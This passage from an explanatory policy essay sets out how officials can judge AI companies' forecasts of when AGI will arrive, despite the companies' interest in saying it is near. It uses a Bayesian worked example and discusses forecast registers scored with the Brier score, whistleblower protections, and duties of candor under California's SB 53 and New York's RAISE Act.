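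Officials had firmer grounds for distrusting Anthropic's policy advice. That month the company proposed a safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, although it had broadly opposed such overrides. One of its senior policy staff then walked back parts of the bill. This gave officials reason to wonder what Anthropic wanted, but no evidence about when AGI would arrive.

AI companies continued to ask for regulation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. The proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

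### Why a motive doesn't refute a forecast

A company that profits from short timelines will often say AGI is near whether or not it is. Its forecast is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near, but it is not evidence that AGI is far off.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within three years. She believes that a developer would say "soon" 95 percent of the time if AGI were coming by then and 70 percent of the time if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, AGI would be coming in 200, and the developer would say "soon" in 190 of those and in 560 of the other 800. AGI arrives in 190 of the 750 cases in which the developer says "soon", so hearing the forecast should raise her estimate from 20 percent to about 25 percent.

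The same calculation gives very different answers for other speakers. Each row of the table starts from 20 percent.

| What the official hears | How often she would hear it if AGI were coming | How often if it weren't | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer says "soon" | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| An independent source says "soon" | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The developer says "not soon" | 5% | 30% | 4% |
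| The developer says "soon" when speaking up is costly | 50% | 10% | 56% |

The ratio between the two middle columns determines how much she should change her estimate. The independent source is four times as likely to say "soon" when AGI is coming as when it isn't, while the developer is only about 1.4 times as likely. The developer's denial has a large effect because it goes against the company's interest.

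In the last row, saying "soon" might bring export controls or a costly delay, so a developer that doubts AGI is near seldom says "soon". Even a developer that believes AGI is near stays quiet half the time. Silence therefore lowers the official's estimate only to about 12 percent, a much smaller drop than the denial causes.

In the worst case, a developer says "soon" just as often whether AGI is coming or not. The official then learns nothing from the forecast and should keep her estimate at 20 percent. She should lower it only if she thinks the developer says "soon" *more* often when AGI isn't coming, and a motive to exaggerate gives no reason to think that. If Cruz was right about rent-seeking, he could ignore what the companies said, but he couldn't infer that they were wrong.

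Ignoring developers' forecasts might not change what an official should do. In the earlier example, $1 billion of preparation could prevent a $10 billion loss, so preparing was worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent. An official who put the probability at 20 percent before seeing any forecasts should prepare even if she ignores every company's forecast.

She can also make the opposite mistake of counting each developer's forecast as separate evidence. If five developers say "soon," her estimate then rises to about 54 percent. But the five have similar interests and watch the same test results. If all five would say "soon" whenever one did, the other four forecasts add no evidence, and her estimate should stay at 25 percent.

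These percentages are all invented, and a real official would have to guess her own. If she thought the developer would say "soon" 90 percent of the time, rather than 70, when AGI wasn't coming, its forecast would move her estimate only to 21 percent. Most of the methods below either replace her guesses with evidence or produce statements that deserve more weight. They are listed roughly in the order she could use them.

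### Separating the forecast from the request

An official can begin by separating a company's claims about AI from its policy requests. Technical staff can then examine the claims while lawyers and economists examine the requests. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and gave the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as his main example. Government testers can check that ability without taking a view on the policies he wanted.

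An official who has assessed a company's forecast separately from its policy request should then ask whether the request would follow if the forecast were true, and whether the company would want it anyway if the forecast were false. This requires little beyond staff time, but separating the two loses some information, since what a company asks for can be a clue to what it believes. A company could get around the exercise by having its executives deliver only the forecast and leaving the request to a trade association or a group it funds. Lobbying disclosures reveal only some of these arrangements.

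### Asking for a definition, dates and probabilities

Amodei wrote that his "worry" was that a swarm "could" take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. That wording is compatible with a probability of 5 percent or 60 percent, so a committee might have asked him how likely such a swarm was to exist by September 12, 2027, and what test would show that it did.

Officials could use a written form to give each company the same definition of AGI and ask for its probabilities that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035. The form would take an afternoon to write. Getting answers would be harder, because lawyers will advise executives not to give numbers and Congress may not want to compel answers. A numerical forecast can also look more precise than the reasoning behind it.

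Companies that choose their own definitions of AGI will choose ones that suit them, so officials should write one definition and use it for every company. A company could still commit itself to very little by giving a probability of 40 or 50 percent for every question. Officials could respond by asking about events in the next six months, which a company that knows its own unreleased models should be able to predict better than chance.

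### Comparing the forecast with filings and internal plans

Once the official has a date, she can compare it with what the company tells people who could sue it. A public filing is the easiest place to look, though Anthropic's S-1 was vague about dates in the passages that reporters quoted. Loan agreements, insurance applications and long leases may be more useful, because they often depend on assumptions about the company's business years ahead.

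A company's internal plans would be even better evidence of what it expects, but to get them officials would need its consent or a subpoena. They would also need people who can understand the plans and keep them secret, since a leak could give a competitor valuable information. Repeated demands might lead executives to put less in writing or to prepare a second set of plans to show officials. Officials can make such evasion harder by asking only for documents the company already uses to guide its spending, such as budgets, because false ones would be awkward to work from.

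### Weighing statements against interest

In a January 2026 essay, which Axios quoted, Amodei named AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He wrote that the companies control large data centers and can influence huge numbers of users, and admitted that this was awkward for a chief executive to say. The remark gives officials a reason to regulate his own company, Anthropic, so it deserves more weight than a claim that AI will cure diseases.

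Anthropic's statement doesn't deserve full weight, because it also invites regulation of the company's competitors, and candor benefits a company that sells itself as the responsible one. An official has to know what the company stood to lose when it made the statement, which takes more work than noticing that the statement sounds modest. Companies can take advantage of officials who don't check by making harmless confessions to earn trust for a more profitable claim.

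Officials could check whether developers followed their statements with actions that cost them money. Altman's promise to slow down without waiting for Congress would become strong evidence only if OpenAI delayed a model it could have sold. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Officials could ask for the dates and amounts.

### Putting the same question to disinterested forecasters

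The official can send her form to people who gain nothing from the answer, such as superforecasters, academics without industry money and the government's own scientists. In the Bayesian example, one such source changed her view much more than the developer did. She would have to pay them and wait weeks or months, and their answers might vary widely.

Truly independent forecasters are hard to find because so many rely on data from the developers. A company could influence them without paying them, by releasing results that show fast progress and withholding those that don't. Officials should therefore ask each forecaster which company evidence she used and what she would have predicted without it. Anthropic and OpenAI now allow some independent assessors to work inside the companies. These assessors can check some of the evidence that outside forecasters never see, although the companies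 can redact what the assessors publish.

### Keeping score

Forecasts are more useful to officials if someone records them and checks them later. A small government office could keep a register and grade each entry with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An executive who gave a 90 percent probability to an event that didn't happen would score 0.81, while one who gave it 60 percent would score 0.36.

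The rule rewards honesty. Suppose an executive privately thinks an event is 70 percent likely. Her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and about 0.27, which is worse, if she exaggerates to 95 percent. She may still accept the worse score if the exaggeration helps raise $10 billion, so a register works best if officials and reporters quote the scores when she next testifies.

The office would be cheap but slow to produce results, since a fair score needs dozens of resolved questions. Companies could improve their averages by forecasting things that were nearly certain, so the office should choose the questions and appoint someone outside the industry to decide what happened. Amodei's warning about the botnet would be a good early entry, provided that he agreed in advance on what would count as its coming true.

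### Protecting insiders who disagree

Employees can tell officials whether a company's public forecast matches what people say at work. SB 53 protects those responsible for managing critical safety risks from retaliation when they report, with reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

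The law may protect an employee who thinks her company is hiding a danger, but it probably doesn't protect one who thinks the company is exaggerating how soon AGI will arrive, because an exaggerated forecast is not in itself a danger to public health. Officials who want to hear from both would need a broader law that protects anyone who reports that a company has misled the government about its own expectations.

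Under such a law, employees might reveal trade secrets or file reports to settle grudges, and someone would have to investigate each complaint. Companies could respond by keeping likely dissenters out of important meetings, or by making employees sign agreements to stay silent or lose their shares, as OpenAI did before Kokotajlo refused to sign.

### Duties of candor in state law

SB 53 also forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials could learn something from these summaries about systems the public has never seen.

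A forecast of when AGI will arrive would usually fall outside this duty, because the law deals with the risks of a company's frontier models, and "we expect AGI by 2029" is a prediction about models that may not exist yet. It would be much easier to pursue a company for telling the state that its newest model couldn't help to build a weapon when the company's own tests showed otherwise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which equals about ten minutes of Anthropic's computing bills if they came to $1 billion a week, as in the earlier example.

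New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers to knowingly make false or materially misleading statements in or about the documents the law requires. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, so its duty of candor also covers safety practices and incidents. Neither state makes a company disclose when it expects AGI, but both could require large developers to include their probabilities of AGI arriving by particular dates in the safety documents they already have to publish. A forecast that a company didn't believe could then be a false statement in a legal document, though the state would still have to prove what the company believed.
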